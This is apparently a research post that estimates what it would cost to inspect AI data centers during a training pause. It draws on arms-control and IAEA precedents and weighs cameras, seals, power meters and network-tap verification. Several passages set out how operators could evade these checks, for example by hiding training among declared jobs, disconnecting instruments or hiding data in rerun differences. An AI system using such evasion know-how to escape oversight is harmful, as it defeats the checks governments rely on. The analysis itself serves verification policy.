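| Programme | People on site | People per round-the-clock post | Cost per site per year, today's dollars | Cost per person-day on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, American inspectors | 30 | 7.5 on site, about 15 on the payroll | $25–50 million | $2,300–4,600 |
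| Magna, American hosts | 50–60 | Mostly escorts | $50–75 million | $2,300–4,100 |
| Chemical destruction plant, about 2008 (estimate) | about 5 | 13 if one is on duty, 6.5 if two | $6 million | $3,100 |
| IAEA in Iran, 2016–2021 | about 8 in the country | No fixed posts | $14 million for the country | $4,800 |
| Reprocessing plant at the IAEA limit (calculated) | about 7 eight-hour visits a day | 5.9 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

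The cost per person-day varies less than the cost per site. It is between about $2,300 and $4,800 in every case, although the programmes ran in different decades and the Iranian figure includes laboratory analysis and equipment. The difference between $6 million and $50 million a year comes mostly from the number of people. Votkinsk had 30 people because it was remote and the treaty allowed that many.

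An American regulator inspecting American data centers should pay less than these figures suggest. Its inspectors could live nearby, as the NRC's resident inspectors do, so the government would not have to fly them in, house them or pay linguists. Inspections under a treaty with China would be more like those at Votkinsk, and the host country would also have to pay for escorts.

### What carries over to data centers

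Gate watching would work at a data center but would take more effort than at Magna. An AI chip is far smaller than a missile stage, so inspectors could not rule out a vehicle for being too small. About 370 H100s could finish a 10^24 run in 90 days. In the usual eight-chip servers, they would fill 46 servers, which could be moved in one lorry or in staff cars over a few weeks. Inspectors would have to search vehicles in both directions, since undeclared chips arriving are as much of a problem as declared chips leaving. Moving the staff car park outside the fence would remove most of the traffic and would cost little at a site still under construction.

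Inspectors could also use seals at data centers. A 100 MW site filled with H100s at 32 to a rack has about 3,300 racks, so sealing each one would take more seals than the IAEA used in all of Iran. At a working site, technicians would break some seals every day to repair servers. Sealing cable trays, unused network ports and the doors of switched-off halls would be more practical.

The INF experience also suggests how to start quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987 and had inspectors at both gates seven months later. For the first six weeks, the Americans used inspectors borrowed from other duties while Hughes hired and trained its own staff, and nobody waited for the equipment. But GAO advised governments to find and hire inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and to provide money before ratification.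 The same would apply to a pause, since cheating is probably most tempting in the first weeks.

Negotiators could also borrow the IAEA's square-root rule, so that the limit on inspection rose with the square root of the number of chips. If a treaty allowed two round-the-clock posts, or 2,190 person-days a year, at a 100 MW site with 105,000 H100-equivalents, a 1 GW campus with ten times as many chips would be allowed √10 times as much inspection, about 6,900 person-days or six posts. That is twice the three-post roster for such a campus, so the limit would reassure operators without hindering inspectors.

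Inspecting objects at the gate does not carry over to AI data centers. A missile stage has a length and diameter that inspectors can measure, and a banned one cannot leave the plant without passing them. A forbidden training run produces a file, which can leave by cable or on a drive in someone's pocket. It may never need to leave, since the operator can use the model on site. Chemical weapons inspectors had an even easier task than missile inspectors, because a destroyed shell stays destroyed, and they eventually went home. By contrast, the chips in a data center can be put to a forbidden use the day after a clean inspection.

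Baker and colleagues describe what inspectors would need to observe the computation itself, including sensors on the chips' power supply and taps on the network between chips. They expect operators to be able to get around such devices until research has advanced considerably. Experience at Votkinsk suggests that the politics could be as hard as the engineering. CargoScan was contentious because an X-ray that could identify an SS-20 might also show how an SS-25 was built. Similarly, a network tap that could identify forbidden training might reveal how a company's permitted models work. The compromise at Votkinsk was a narrow measurement of one part of the missile. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably an inspection of the speed limits on the network between groups of chips.

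Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may never observe a violation directly, because a party that is cheating may refuse to cooperate. A treaty could treat that refusal as evidence of cheating, as nuclear agreements do, or as a violation in itself. This works best when inspectors have clear, specific rights. The INF protocol, for example, forbade the host to interfere with the inspectors' equipment or restrict their access to it. A clause that promised only "appropriate access" to a data center would give a company many ways to refuse inspectors without breaking the agreement.

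The INF arrangement was also symmetrical, with one plant monitored in each country. Gate monitoring failed in the talks on conventional forces in Europe, where it would have exposed European factories but not those in the United States and Canada, and many European governments refused to risk their technical secrets. AI data centers are distributed at least as unevenly, since nearly all the large running sites on Epoch's list are American. A treaty that put inspectors at all of them would open far more of America's industry to inspection than of China's. American companies would have more reason to object, unless the treaty also let inspectors look for unlisted Chinese sites.

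## How far instruments can replace people on site

American inspectors monitored the Votkinsk site for 18 months before their X-ray machine was in place. Inspections under a pause on AI training would probably also start with people and add equipment later. Once the equipment worked, the cost would depend on how many inspectors a regulator could withdraw.

Instruments can save the most staff outside office hours. Filling two posts around the clock takes 12 people, while filling them only during weekday office hours takes about three, so an instrument that lets both posts stand empty the rest of the time saves about nine people per site. An instrument that only speeds up daytime work saves much less, and one that gives frequent false alarms could add work.

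### Cameras and seals

A camera saves inspectors' hours by replacing a patrol. Inspectors mount it to cover a cage door or a row of racks, in a housing that shows damage if anyone opens it. The camera cryptographically signs each picture, so a forged picture would fail a later check. Software discards pictures in which nothing moves, and a person looks at the rest. An electronic seal can report over a network that someone has opened it, so inspectors don't have to visit it to check, as they do with an ordinary seal.

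The IAEA has used both for decades. In the mid-2010s it had roughly 1,400 cameras at some 250 facilities, many of them pointed at things that seldom move, such as spent fuel in a pool. In a working data center, equipment moves every day. A 100 MW site has about 13,000 eight-chip servers. If technicians opened 2% of them each month, that would be about nine a day. At 15 minutes each, an inspector would need a little over two hours a day to match the recordings with the repair log, which is well within one weekday job.

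*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that equipment for checking a treaty should be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's, because no device is tamper-proof against a determined government. Tamper-evident equipment does not stop interference, so somebody must be close enough to respond to it. People also have to install the cameras, repair them and replace broken seals. Baker and colleagues list suitable server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

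### What the IAEA saved with remote monitoring

The IAEA's inspections of ordinary power reactors show how much monitoring can reduce inspectors' travel. Under its traditional rules, the agency visited four times a year, once to check the whole inventory and three times in between, so that it could detect any diversion of spent fuel within three months. In countries where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it now makes only the yearly inventory visit and a few random inspections, which cuts visits by up to three quarters.

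Cameras account for only part of the reduction in inspection days. The agency also relaxed its deadline for detecting a diversion of spent fuel from three months to a year, after those countries gave it wider rights of access. A data center regulator could save inspection days in the same way if the pause banned only very large runs, which take weeks. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, it could not relax the deadline, however good its cameras were.

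Iran is the better example of what happens when a government stops cooperating. While the 2015 deal was working, cameras there took several hundred thousand pictures a day, and the agency had an average of about eight inspectors in the country. At 200,000 pictures a day, each inspector would have had 25,000 to review, too many to look at without software. In February 2021 Iran stopped sharing the recordings but let the cameras run. An attack on a centrifuge workshop that June destroyed one camera, and the agency never recovered that camera's recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency later concluded that it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had built.

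An agreement that relied on remote monitoring would need inspectors in reserve, because hiring them after a camera feed stopped would take months. They would also need the right to enter as soon as a feed stopped.

### Power meters

Meters could save more than cameras, because they measure the computing itself. Once inspectors have a reference recording of an approved job, a monitor can compare it with the current the chips draw and raise an alarm when the two differ.

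*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reports a test of this method on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most AI data centers use. The test covered 23.4 hours of recordings and 188 episodes of hidden training. The monitor caught all 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and gave one alarm for every 8.8 hours of declared work.

The detection result is strong for the kinds of cheating in the test. With 188 successes out of 188, the true miss rate for similar episodes is probably below 1.6%. An operator who knew the method would try something different, though, and the false alarms are a serious problem at scale. If every chip at a 100 MW site had its own monitor with the same error rate, the site would produce

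105,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,900 alarms an hour.

To get down to one false alarm per 12-hour shift, engineers would have to cut the rate by a factor of about 140,000. That may be less hopeless than it sounds, because forbidden runs last for hours on hundreds of chips, so software could ignore any alarm that did not persist or spread to neighbouring chips. This would work less well if false alarms on different chips tended to come at the same time, as they might well do after a software update that changed the power draw of thousands of chips at once.

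The method also fails if the reference recording includes hidden training, because the monitor would then accept that training as normal. Somebody therefore has to supervise each recording. As of April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* had found no published study that measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. There is now one measured rate, from 23.4 hours of recordings.

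Whole-building electricity meters already exist, but they are too coarse to detect some training runs at a working site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the power of a 100 MW site, much less than the 1% error a meter might have.

Software that sorts jobs by type would reduce the number that people must read. The same paper cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using power, network and chip-usage data from cooperative operators. At a site with 1,000 jobs a day, a 5% error rate would leave 50 wrong labels. If an inspector needed half an hour to resolve each one, that would be 25 hours of work a day. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who try to fool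 them.

Counters inside the chip would be better still. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for debugging, and an operator could access them through the chip's firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centers. If work began now, inspectors could start relying on them sometime between 2032 and 2034.

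Installing the sensors would also take inspectors' time. If one inspector and one technician could fit and test sensors on ten servers a day, a 100 MW site would take 1,300 days of the inspector's time, or about seven inspector-years. Ten a day is a guess, but even at 30 a day, the work would take more than two inspector-years.

### Recording network traffic and re-running samples

A recorder on the network would let inspectors check work after the event. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator and the inspectors need not trust each other's digital devices:

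1. Taps on the cables copy the data that passes between the chips.
2. A device computes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data and gives it to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints at random, and the operator must load the matching data into a secure computer. Any change to the data would change its fingerprint.
4. The secure computer re-runs that piece of work and releases only a report in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

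Choosing work at random keeps the number of checks small. A run of 10^24 operations uses about 800,000 chip-hours at 35% of peak speed, out of 227 million at a 100 MW site over 90 days. If a forbidden run of that size were spread over the 90 days, inspectors who checked nine or ten random pieces of work a day would have a 95% chance of catching it before it finished. The chance would be about the same if the operator instead used every chip for eight hours, because inspectors would expect to check forbidden work about as many times in those hours as over the three months of the slower run. To have the same chance of catching the slower run by its halfway point, they would need about 19 checks a day.

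That meets the standard in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. But the arithmetic assumes that the recorders cover every link and that a re-run reliably exposes a false record.

Re-runs do not always give identical results, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits. *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) presents a method that tolerates such differences when checking samples of outsourced computation, along with a working open-source implementation in Python. But a government looking for hidden training faces a harder problem than a customer checking a supplier's results, because an operator could hide information in the differences that the check allows.

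*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* deals with data centers that only run finished models, and lists three conditions, at least one of which an operator would have to meet before its writer felt confident that checks would substantially slow training:

- The chips prove that declared work occupies more than 95% of their computing.
- The operator wipes their memory every few minutes, so that a training run keeps losing its progress.
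- Re-running the outputs leaves less than 0.01% of their capacity for hidden messages.

The writer knew of no prototype that met any of them. The first would help less at a larger site. If 5% of the chips at a 100 MW site were unaccounted for, they would need about 21 months for a run of 10^26 operations but six days for one of 10^24. At a 1 GW campus, the unaccounted 5% could finish the larger run in about two months.

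Recording and re-running would mainly replace specialists who review code, and would do little to reduce the night shift. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that depends partly on physical monitoring, so someone has to make sure nobody bypasses a tap, adds an unrecorded cable or opens the secure computer. Baker and colleagues think engineers could fit taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. They list designing the taps, or finding suitable ones on the market, as unfinished work.

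### Whether a pause today would switch the data centers off

A pause that began now might have to do without these instruments because they are still immature. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey dated 1 December on the forum LessWrong, concludes that governments agreeing to a pause now would probably have to switch the data centers off and check them with inspectors and satellites. Operators could restart them once the instruments were ready. The survey's writer says he is not an expert and used AI heavily.

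Specialists give the claim some support. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that rules based on training compute rely on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to be confident that China had stopped.

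The field is also small. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, counted about 40 people at a first workshop on verifying AI treaties. By May 2026 a broader workshop on checking AI systems from outside drew more than 100 (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In August, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) still described the builders as a small group of engineers. Amodo, a company working on the tools, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government in July to support such work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also recommend that the government speed it up.

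Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, is more hopeful. She argues that governments could stop companies from building more powerful systems tomorrow while people went on using today's chatbots. She is right that a pause would allow this, since answering users' questions doesn't require new training. But a company that keeps its chips running could use them to cheat, and the survey is about proving to a rival that it hasn't.

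The survey's claim therefore holds best when rivals sign a treaty with a low limit. If the limit were 10^24 operations, inspectors at a working 100 MW site would have to account for 99.65% of the chip-hours, and no available tool can do that. At a switched-off site, they could rely on meters, seals and patrols, with satellites checking whether cooling fans had restarted. The claim is too pessimistic for a pause among American companies that forbade only runs above 10^26 operations. A 100 MW site could keep running while inspectors checked the largest jobs, which might account for the necessary 65% of chip-hours, and the government could punish companies that lied.

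Scher and Thiergart's limit on network speed between groups of chips would let some sites reopen early because it needs no new monitoring device. Operators would first have to rewire their halls. The obvious sites to start with would be those that only run models to answer questions in text.

The survey compares current research with Plan A, a proposed American-Chinese deal to regulate AI that also adds its strongest controls later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections, and their chips would "eventually" have cryptographic software that lets either government halt the chips. Registration and inspection could start without that software.

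### Four ways to staff the sites

A regulator could combine people and instruments in at least four ways. The headcounts below cover the 44 American sites with at least 100 MW and are based on the earlier rosters of 14 people for an ordinary site and 24 for a campus. The five sites above 500 MW are counted as campuses.

| Staffing model | Inspectors and specialists | Most likely to miss | Someone must reach the chips within |
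|---|---|---|---|
| People at every site at all hours | 666 | Forbidden work hidden among permitted jobs | Minutes |
| All hours at the five largest sites, monthly visits elsewhere | 135 | Nearly anything at the other 39 sites | Minutes at the five; a day elsewhere |
| Day residents, remote watch at night | 240 | Whatever the instruments miss at night | One hour |
| Roving teams with surprise visits | 90 | Short runs between visits | A day |

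Keeping inspectors at every site at all hours could start without new instruments, and it is the best of the four models for a treaty between rivals. Adding night inspectors does little to reveal what a chip is computing, so they would mostly catch physical changes. None of the four models would cover sites below 100 MW.

Keeping inspectors on site at all hours at only the five largest campuses would take 120 people. Sending two inspectors to each of the other 39 sites for two days a month, with a day for travel and reports, would add about 15. The five campuses have only 29% of the known running power, so a company could move a forbidden run to a 300 MW site and know that no inspector would be there on most days. This arrangement makes more sense if the pause forbids only runs that need several hundred megawatts to finish quickly.

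**Day residents with a remote night watch.** Each ordinary site gets three residents to cover two weekday desks, plus one specialist. Each campus gets six people. Remote monitoring needs one control-room post for every five sites, or nine posts staffed by 53 people. This arrangement takes about 430 fewer jobs than keeping people at every site at all hours, but the entire saving depends on instruments that the operator could disconnect. At a site with three residents, each would be on call one week in three, and more than an occasional false alarm at night would soon exhaust them.

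Suppose that a roving team of four inspectors arrives unannounced at each site 24 times a year, at random, and stays for 48 hours in 12-hour shifts. With eight hours each for travel and reports, this takes about 91 people. The chance that a visit would overlap with a 33-day run of 10^26 operations is about 90%. For an eight-hour run of 10^24 operations it is about 14%, so the team would depend on logs to discover most short runs. The visits must also come without warning, because an operator with a day's notice could finish a short run and remove the evidence. The IAEA usually has to give at least 24 hours' notice when it asks for access beyond its routine inspections.

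How quickly an inspector must respond to an alarm depends on what the operator could do in the meantime. A crew stealing the 46 servers needed for a slow run of 10^24 operations would take almost four hours if it loaded one every five minutes. If a camera went dark as the theft began, an inspector who arrived within an hour would find most of the servers still there. The 12-hour travel limit in the draft treaty would be far too long.

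An inspector responding to a suspicious power reading has to arrive before the forbidden run ends. A 100,000-chip cluster would finish 10^24 operations in about eight hours, or in under three on the faster assumptions used earlier. An inspector who took an hour to arrive would find between an eighth and a third of the run complete. The same cluster needs 12 to 33 days for 10^26 operations, so a team could arrive the next day.

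At a 1 GW campus, even an hour's delay is too long, because the chips could finish 10^24 operations in about 46 minutes if they could all work on one job. Remote monitoring there would need a way to cut the power from outside, and no operator would accept an automatic cutoff with today's false-alarm rates. It would be safer to keep people at the five campuses at all hours and use resident inspectors during the day, with a remote watch, at the other 39 sites. This would take about 320 people in total.

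## What continuous coverage would cost a year

Keeping inspectors at all hours at the 44 large American sites would take 666 people. The simplest way to price their time is to use a rate that a regulator already charges. Under its 2026 fee rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills companies $337 for each hour its professional staff spend on their applications and inspections. One post takes 8,760 hours a year, so it would cost

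8,760 × $337 ≈ $2.95 million a year.

Calculating the cost by headcount gives the same answer. An inspector works 1,481 hours a year, which costs about $499,000 at $337 an hour, and covering one post continuously takes 5.9 inspectors.

### What the $337 covers

The NRC adds up three parts of its budget and divides the total by the hours its direct staff work. In 2026 it had 1,582.1 full-time equivalents of direct staff working 1,481 hours each, or 2.34 million hours in total.

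| Part of the rate | 2026 budget | Per hour, 2025 | Per hour, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits of staff who do the licensing and inspection | $361.3 million | $148 | $154 |
| Their supervisors, assistants, travel and training | $115.3 million | $47 | $49 |
| Head office, including computing, personnel and finance | $312.3 million | $122 | $133 |
| **Total** | **$788.9 million** | **$318** | **$337** |

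The hourly parts don't add up exactly to the totals because of rounding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers*, written when the planned rate was $336, put the full cost of one direct employee at $497,208.

The rate already includes supervision, travel and a head office, so the last term of the cost equation is zero when this rate is used to price an inspector-year. Adding a head office separately would count about $1.2 million per post twice. The rate also includes routine training, because the NRC budgets for it directly and the 1,481 hours exclude it.

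The rate excludes contracts for direct inspection and licensing work, which the NRC generally bills to companies separately. A data center programme would therefore have to add the cost of any cameras, meters and other equipment it bought from contractors.

The hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 even though the budget it is based on fell by 3.3%. The NRC had about 121 fewer direct staff than the year before, mainly because employees took the government's offers to resign, and each remaining employee worked slightly fewer direct hours, so total direct hours fell by 8.7%. Head-office spending hardly changed, and spreading it over fewer hours accounts for $11 of the $19 increase.

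The same effect would work in reverse if the NRC, or an agency like it, inspected the data centers. If it hired 666 inspectors with the usual pay, supervision and travel, and its head office didn't grow, the new staff would cost about $200 million a year instead of $332 million, and the NRC's average rate would fall to about $297. The head office would have to grow somewhat to serve 40% more staff, so the true cost is probably between $200 million and $332 million. A new agency would have to build its own head office and might not save anything.

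### Lower and higher pay

The NRC's rate reflects its own mix of staff, and inspectors at data centers might earn less or more. The Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table 2026-RUS*, which covers federal jobs in places without a special local rate, lists annual pay of $106,437 to $138,370 for grade 13, a common grade for experienced federal engineers.

The low case uses the middle of that range, about $122,400, plus an assumed 36% for benefits. Federal employees also receive 10% more for work between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., 25% more on Sundays and double pay on holidays. These premiums add about 12% when averaged over every hour of the year. The total is $181,000 per inspector-year, or $1.07 million per post, excluding supervisors and head office.

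That is probably too little for a programme that has to hire quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* gives $115,711 to $150,426 for grade 13 around Dallas, and the agency pays more at remote plants. Its *Senior Resident Inspector (BWR/TL) Job in Monticello, MN* (2026) advertised $150,837 to $191,979 for a grade 14 inspector at a plant in Minnesota. The agency advertised the job again in a notice that closed on 12 May, which suggests the first attempt did not fill it. Inspectors may also receive a 15% retention payment every year, which would bring pay for the Monticello job to between $173,000 and $221,000.

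AI companies pay even more for people who know their equipment. OpenAI's *Datacenter Networking Technician* lists $157,000 to $302,000 plus equity, and Anthropic offers $365,000 to $435,000 to run data center hardware operations. The high case assumes pay of $300,000, plus the same additions for benefits and night work, plus the NRC's overhead of about $270,000 per person.

| Case | Pay, benefits and premiums | Overhead | Cost per inspector-year | One post | Two posts |
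|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: grade 13 pay, no overhead | $181,000 | none | $181,000 | $1.07 million | $2.1 million |
| NRC rate | $228,000 | $270,000 | $499,000 | $2.95 million | $5.9 million |
| High: pay near that of AI infrastructure staff | $444,000 | $270,000 | $714,000 | $4.22 million | $8.4 million |

Most of the gap between the low case and the NRC rate comes from overhead. If the grade 13 inspectors had the NRC's overhead, a post would cost $2.67 million, only about 10% less than at the NRC rate. A government that wants a cheap inspectorate would therefore save more by housing it in an existing agency than by hiring junior staff.

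The NRC rate also excludes the small cost of night premiums, because NRC inspectors seldom work nights. Premiums at the same percentages would add about $85,000 per post, or 3%, which is not included in the estimates below.

The government could not pay $300,000 under current law. The NRC's pay table stops at the legal limit of $197,200, which is below the middle of the range for OpenAI's technicians. Congress could exempt the new agency from the limit, or the agency could hire a contractor, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. But most inspectors on shift would be technicians checking seals and gates, and federal pay for that work is probably competitive in much of the country. If only the specialists received the high-case amount, the cost of the 666 people would rise by about $27 million, or 8%.

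### The cost at 99 sites

Epoch AI's November list of 99 sites gives a simple first total. This is the cost of the posts alone, without specialists or equipment.

| Posts per site | Inspectors | Low case | NRC rate | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 586 | $106 million | $292 million | $418 million |
| 2 | 1,171 | $212 million | $585 million | $837 million |
| 3 | 1,757 | $318 million | $877 million | $1,255 million |

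The middle figure, $585 million for two posts at every site, is a reasonable number to remember, but it is too high for a programme starting today because not all 99 sites are both large and running. Two posts at each of the 48 sites known to be running with at least 100 MW would cost $283 million.

### Equipment, housing, clearances and training

None of the proposals for inspecting AI data centers includes a price for the equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect monitoring hardware to cost little to develop, because engineers could adapt existing technology, but they warn that extra physical security could be expensive. The figures here are therefore guesses, except for the price of computing hardware, which Epoch AI puts at about $30 billion per gigawatt. At 1,050 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is about $29,000 per H100-equivalent.

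An ordinary site might need:

- 300 cameras at $5,000 each with installation, or $1.5 million
- a 64-chip cluster for re-running samples of work, or $1.8 million
- meters, seals, network taps and a secure room, for perhaps $1.7 million

The equipment would cost $5 million, or $1 million a year if it lasts five years. A campus with five buildings might need three times as much. If every chip also needed its own $100 power sensor, a 100 MW site would spend another $10.5 million, tripling its equipment bill.

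Housing costs little when inspectors live nearby. The NRC pays some new resident inspectors a one-time relocation incentive of 15% to 30% of yearly pay, or $22,500 to $45,000 on a $150,000 salary. Inspectors can now stay at one plant for up to ten years, which spreads out that cost.

Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would have to live at the site. Six people working 56 hours a week could fill two posts while another six rested at home, and the payroll would be about the same as for local staff. Rooms and meals at $200 a day would cost about $440,000 a year. Flights for 15 crew changes a year, at roughly $5,000 per person, would add $450,000. At the ratio the Americans needed at Magna, six inspectors would require 10 to 12 escorts from the host country, who would cost $5 million to $6 million a year at the NRC rate. A treaty could therefore nearly double the cost of an ordinary site, though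 the host country would pay most of the increase.

New inspectors also need clearances and training before they can work a shift alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires trainees to take classroom courses before it certifies them as inspectors. If training took six months at the full inspector-year cost, preparing 666 people would cost $166 million. Background checks at $10,000 each, which is another guess, would cost $7 million.

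Starting a programme at the 44 American sites would therefore take about $470 million:

| Start-up item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Equipment: $5 million at 39 sites, $15 million at five campuses | $270 million |
| Six months' training for 666 people | $166 million |
| Relocation | $15–30 million |
| Background checks | $7 million |

A one-year pause would cost about $800 million including start-up, twice the annual cost of a long pause. Borrowing inspectors from other agencies would let the programme begin sooner but wouldn't save much, because the borrowed staff would also need training.

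### The four staffing models

The next table gives the yearly cost of the four staffing models at three size thresholds. It uses the NRC rate, rosters of 14 people for an ordinary site and 24 for a campus of at least 500 MW, and equipment costs of $1 million and $3 million a year. Models that rely only on visits include no permanent equipment. Amounts are in millions of 2026 dollars, rounded to two significant figures, and exclude start-up costs other than equipment.

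| Threshold and staffing model | US, Nov 2026 | Known sites worldwide, Nov 2026 | US, end 2028 | Known sites worldwide, end 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 MW** | | | | |
| People at every site at all hours | 390 | 420 | 630 | 690 |
| All hours at campuses, monthly visits elsewhere | 82 | 83 | 280 | 310 |
| Day residents, remote watch at night | 170 | 190 | 280 | 310 |
| Roving teams with surprise visits | 46 | 50 | 65 | 71 |
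| **500 MW** | | | | |
| People at every site at all hours | 75 | 75 | 270 | 300 |
| Day residents, remote watch at night | 33 | 33 | 120 | 130 |
| Roving teams with surprise visits | 5 | 5 | 19 | 21 |
| **1,000 MW** | | | | |
| People at every site at all hours | 30 | 30 | 120 | 130 |
| Day residents, remote watch at night | 15 | 15 | 54 | 60 |
| Roving teams with surprise visits | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

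At 500 MW and above, every site is a campus, so monthly visits drop out and the second model becomes the first.

The worldwide columns cover only the sites Epoch has found. If there are about 80 sites above 100 MW, and the 32 missing ones are ordinary, full coverage today would cost about $670 million instead of $420 million. All the columns use American staff costs, but Chinese inspectors would probably cost their own government less.

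Full coverage of the American sites would cost 63% more by the end of 2028, although the number of sites would rise by only 43%, because the number of campuses would grow from five to 18. Stationing inspectors around the clock only at campuses is cheap now, but its cost would more than triple by then, matching that of day residents with a remote watch at every site.

Staffing the campuses at all hours and the other sites with day residents, as suggested earlier, would cost about $215 million a year for the 44 American sites now and $430 million for 63 sites at the end of 2028. This is more than the remote-watch model would cost, because night staff at the campuses are expensive.

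Replacing round-the-clock staff with day residents saves $213 million a year at the 44 sites, or about $4.8 million per site. Remote watching would be cheaper than round-the-clock staffing if the additional sensors, data links and alarm checks cost less than that.

The 2028 figures could be too low for the largest sites. The three-post roster was designed for a 1 GW campus, but Epoch AI lists five planned sites with 1,531 to 2,263 MW. Two more posts at each of these sites would add about $30 million a year. If the NRC rate rose another 5.9% each year, staff costs would be about 12% higher by 2028.

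### Which input matters most

The table below starts from full coverage of the 44 American sites at $386 million a year and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Central value | High value | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per inspector-year | $181,000 | $499,000 | $714,000 | 175–530 |
| Posts at each site | One fewer | 2, or 3 at a campus | One more | 256–516 |
| Equipment | Half | $1 million, or $3 million at a campus | Triple | 359–494 |
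| Number of sites | 38 | 44 | 54 | 338–466 |
| Relief factor | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 339–404 |

The range for the number of sites comes from the earlier test of Epoch's power estimates, which lowered the worldwide count by six or raised it by ten. The relief factor is lowest if inspectors do much of their paperwork and training on watch, and highest if handovers take half an hour.

Cost per inspector-year has the widest range of the inputs, but its low end is hard to reach because it assumes that somebody else pays for supervisors and offices. With the NRC's overhead included, grade 13 pay would reduce the total only to $355 million. The number of posts therefore most deserves debate, because an extra post at each of the 44 sites costs $130 million a year and the case for the second and third posts rests on untested judgments.

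The government's choices affect the total even more than these uncertainties do. Raising the threshold from 100 to 500 MW would cut the cost of full coverage in the United States from $386 million to $75 million, and lowering it to 50 MW would raise the cost to about $490 million. Switching to roving teams would save $340 million. A legislator could therefore settle most of the budget by deciding how large a training run the pause should catch and how quickly inspectors must catch it.

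Coverage also costs much more per unit of computing at small sites. An ordinary site costs about $8 million a year to cover, or $76 for each H100-equivalent at a 100 MW site. The same calculation gives $14 at a 1 GW campus and about $250 at CoreWeave's 28 MW site in Dalton. These differences are a reason to let companies consolidate chips into fewer buildings, as the draft treaty allows, or to use visits instead of continuous coverage at small sites.

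### Comparison with existing inspection programmes

The estimate's cost per inspector is in line with that of the older programmes, which suggests the estimate is not badly wrong. The next table divides each programme's yearly cost per site, in today's dollars, by the number of people on its payroll for that site.

| Programme | Cost per site | People on the payroll | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
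| 100 MW data center, two posts, with equipment | $8.0 million | 14 | $570,000 |
| Chemical weapons destruction plant, about 2008 | $6 million | about 13 | $460,000 |
| Votkinsk, American inspectors | $25–50 million | about 60 | $420,000–830,000 |

Votkinsk cost three to six times as much per site because it employed more than four times as many people, many of them in jobs that wouldn't exist at a data center in Ohio. The chemical weapons figure depends on several assumptions of its own, so it may be close to the estimate partly by luck.

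Comparing the estimate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's spending shows whether the total per site is out of line, but it is a weaker test of the hourly cost because both use the same rate. The agency budgeted $682.4 million for operating power reactors in 2026, or about $12 million for each of roughly 55 sites. That budget includes licensing and research, which this estimate leaves out. At the full-cost rate, the 483 posts the agency requested for overseeing reactors would cost about $241 million, or $4.4 million per site.

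A data center with two posts would therefore cost nearly twice as much to inspect as a nuclear plant. It would have six times as many resident inspectors, but the difference in cost is much smaller because the NRC also pays for visiting specialists, managers and analysts who don't live near a plant. A nuclear plant costs less to inspect because the NRC relies on operators to report trouble at night.

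### Comparison with what the industry spends

Continuous coverage is cheap compared with the data centers themselves. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including hardware, buildings and land. Inspection would cost $8 million a year at a 100 MW site, or 0.18% of the site's $4.4 billion cost, and about $15 million a year at a 1 GW campus, or 0.03% of its $44 billion cost.

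The site-by-site figures give a similar result. In Globaia's copy of Epoch's data, the 86 listed sites had a capital cost of $502 billion in September 2026, rising to $1.34 trillion by December 2028 if construction goes to plan. By then, full coverage of the known sites above 100 MW would cost about $690 million a year, or 0.05% of that capital cost.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are also spending far more each year than any version of the programme would cost. Their latest forecasts for 2026 capital spending total $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) and *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (EconoTimes, 2026). Two posts at all 99 sites would cost $585 million a year, about 0.08% of that total.

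The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, or $585 million about every six hours. In October, Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. That $5 billion would pay for more than eight years of the 99-site programme.

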